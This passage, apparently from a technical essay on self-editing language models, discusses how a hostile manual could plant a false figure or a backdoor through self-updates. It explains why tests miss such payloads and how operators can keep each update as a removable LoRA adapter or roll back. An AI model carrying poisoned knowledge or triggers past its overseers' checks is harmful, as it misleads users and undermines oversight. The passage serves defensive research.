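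*DoppelVet* (2026) reports the strongest published result for checking a whole series of updates. Two updates can get the same result on a system's own check and still differ in safety, so the method constructs such an alternative to each proposed update, runs both from the same starting state, and compares what they do. Over ten rounds of self-updating, it lowered the share of runs that declined from 30.39% to 0.43%. Those updates were programs and text memories, which are easier to inspect than weights, so the figures may not carry over to a self-editing model.

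None of these safety tests would catch the false pressure, and they would miss a backdoor unless a test question happened to contain its trigger. Factual questions would help only on subjects where the operator already has trusted answers.

For new subjects, the operator could ask the original model and the updated copy the same questions about the valve and send any changed answers to an engineer. The engineer would see that the answer for the pressure had changed to 9 bar and could look it up. But an honest manual would also change many answers, so the engineer would have to check most of what the system learned, and self-editing is meant to save that work.

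Several surveys recommend testing before release but report no experiments applying it to weight updates. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) proposes building tests from past failures, releasing updates in stages and reversing them automatically when safety metrics fall. It acknowledges that these steps slow improvement and suggests stricter checks for systems that can do more harm. Shao and colleagues include similar steps in a checklist they did not test.

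### Keeping each update as a removable adapter

Since some payloads will pass every test, an operator also needs a way to remove an update later. With LoRA, the operator can store the correction from each document separately, so that after n documents each weight matrix is

W = W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + BₙAₙ.

Subtracting BₖAₖ removes the direct contribution of document k. This follows from arithmetic. The adapters take up little storage. At rank 32, an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 96 million parameters, or roughly 190 megabytes at two bytes each. Adapters for a thousand documents would take about 190 gigabytes.

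The operator must still find out that document k was hostile, and removing its adapter also removes every true fact the model learned from the same manual.

An adapter is harder to remove once later updates have been trained on top of it. The system trained adapter k + 1 on a model that already contained adapter k, so the weights of adapter k + 1 are adjusted to changes that disappear when adapter k is subtracted. Later self-edits may also contain the false information. If the updated assistant wrote "9 bar" into its self-edit for a page about pumps, the false figure is now in both adapters, and subtracting the first leaves it in the second.

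The operator could avoid both problems by training each adapter separately, starting from the original weights and using self-edits written by the frozen original model. The operator could then load only the adapters a question needs, much as a cartridge is loaded for a single document, or add them all together. Adapters trained separately may interfere with one another when added, however.

The surest repair is to return to the version saved before document k and reprocess the documents that followed it. If the hostile manual was the 40th of 200, that means repeating 160 updates, along with any tests each had to pass. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, found little evidence on how to repair the later states that develop from a bad one, or on whether a removed influence returns once a system resumes learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide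 to Agentic AI* (2026) advises operators of current production systems not to let agents modify their own weights.
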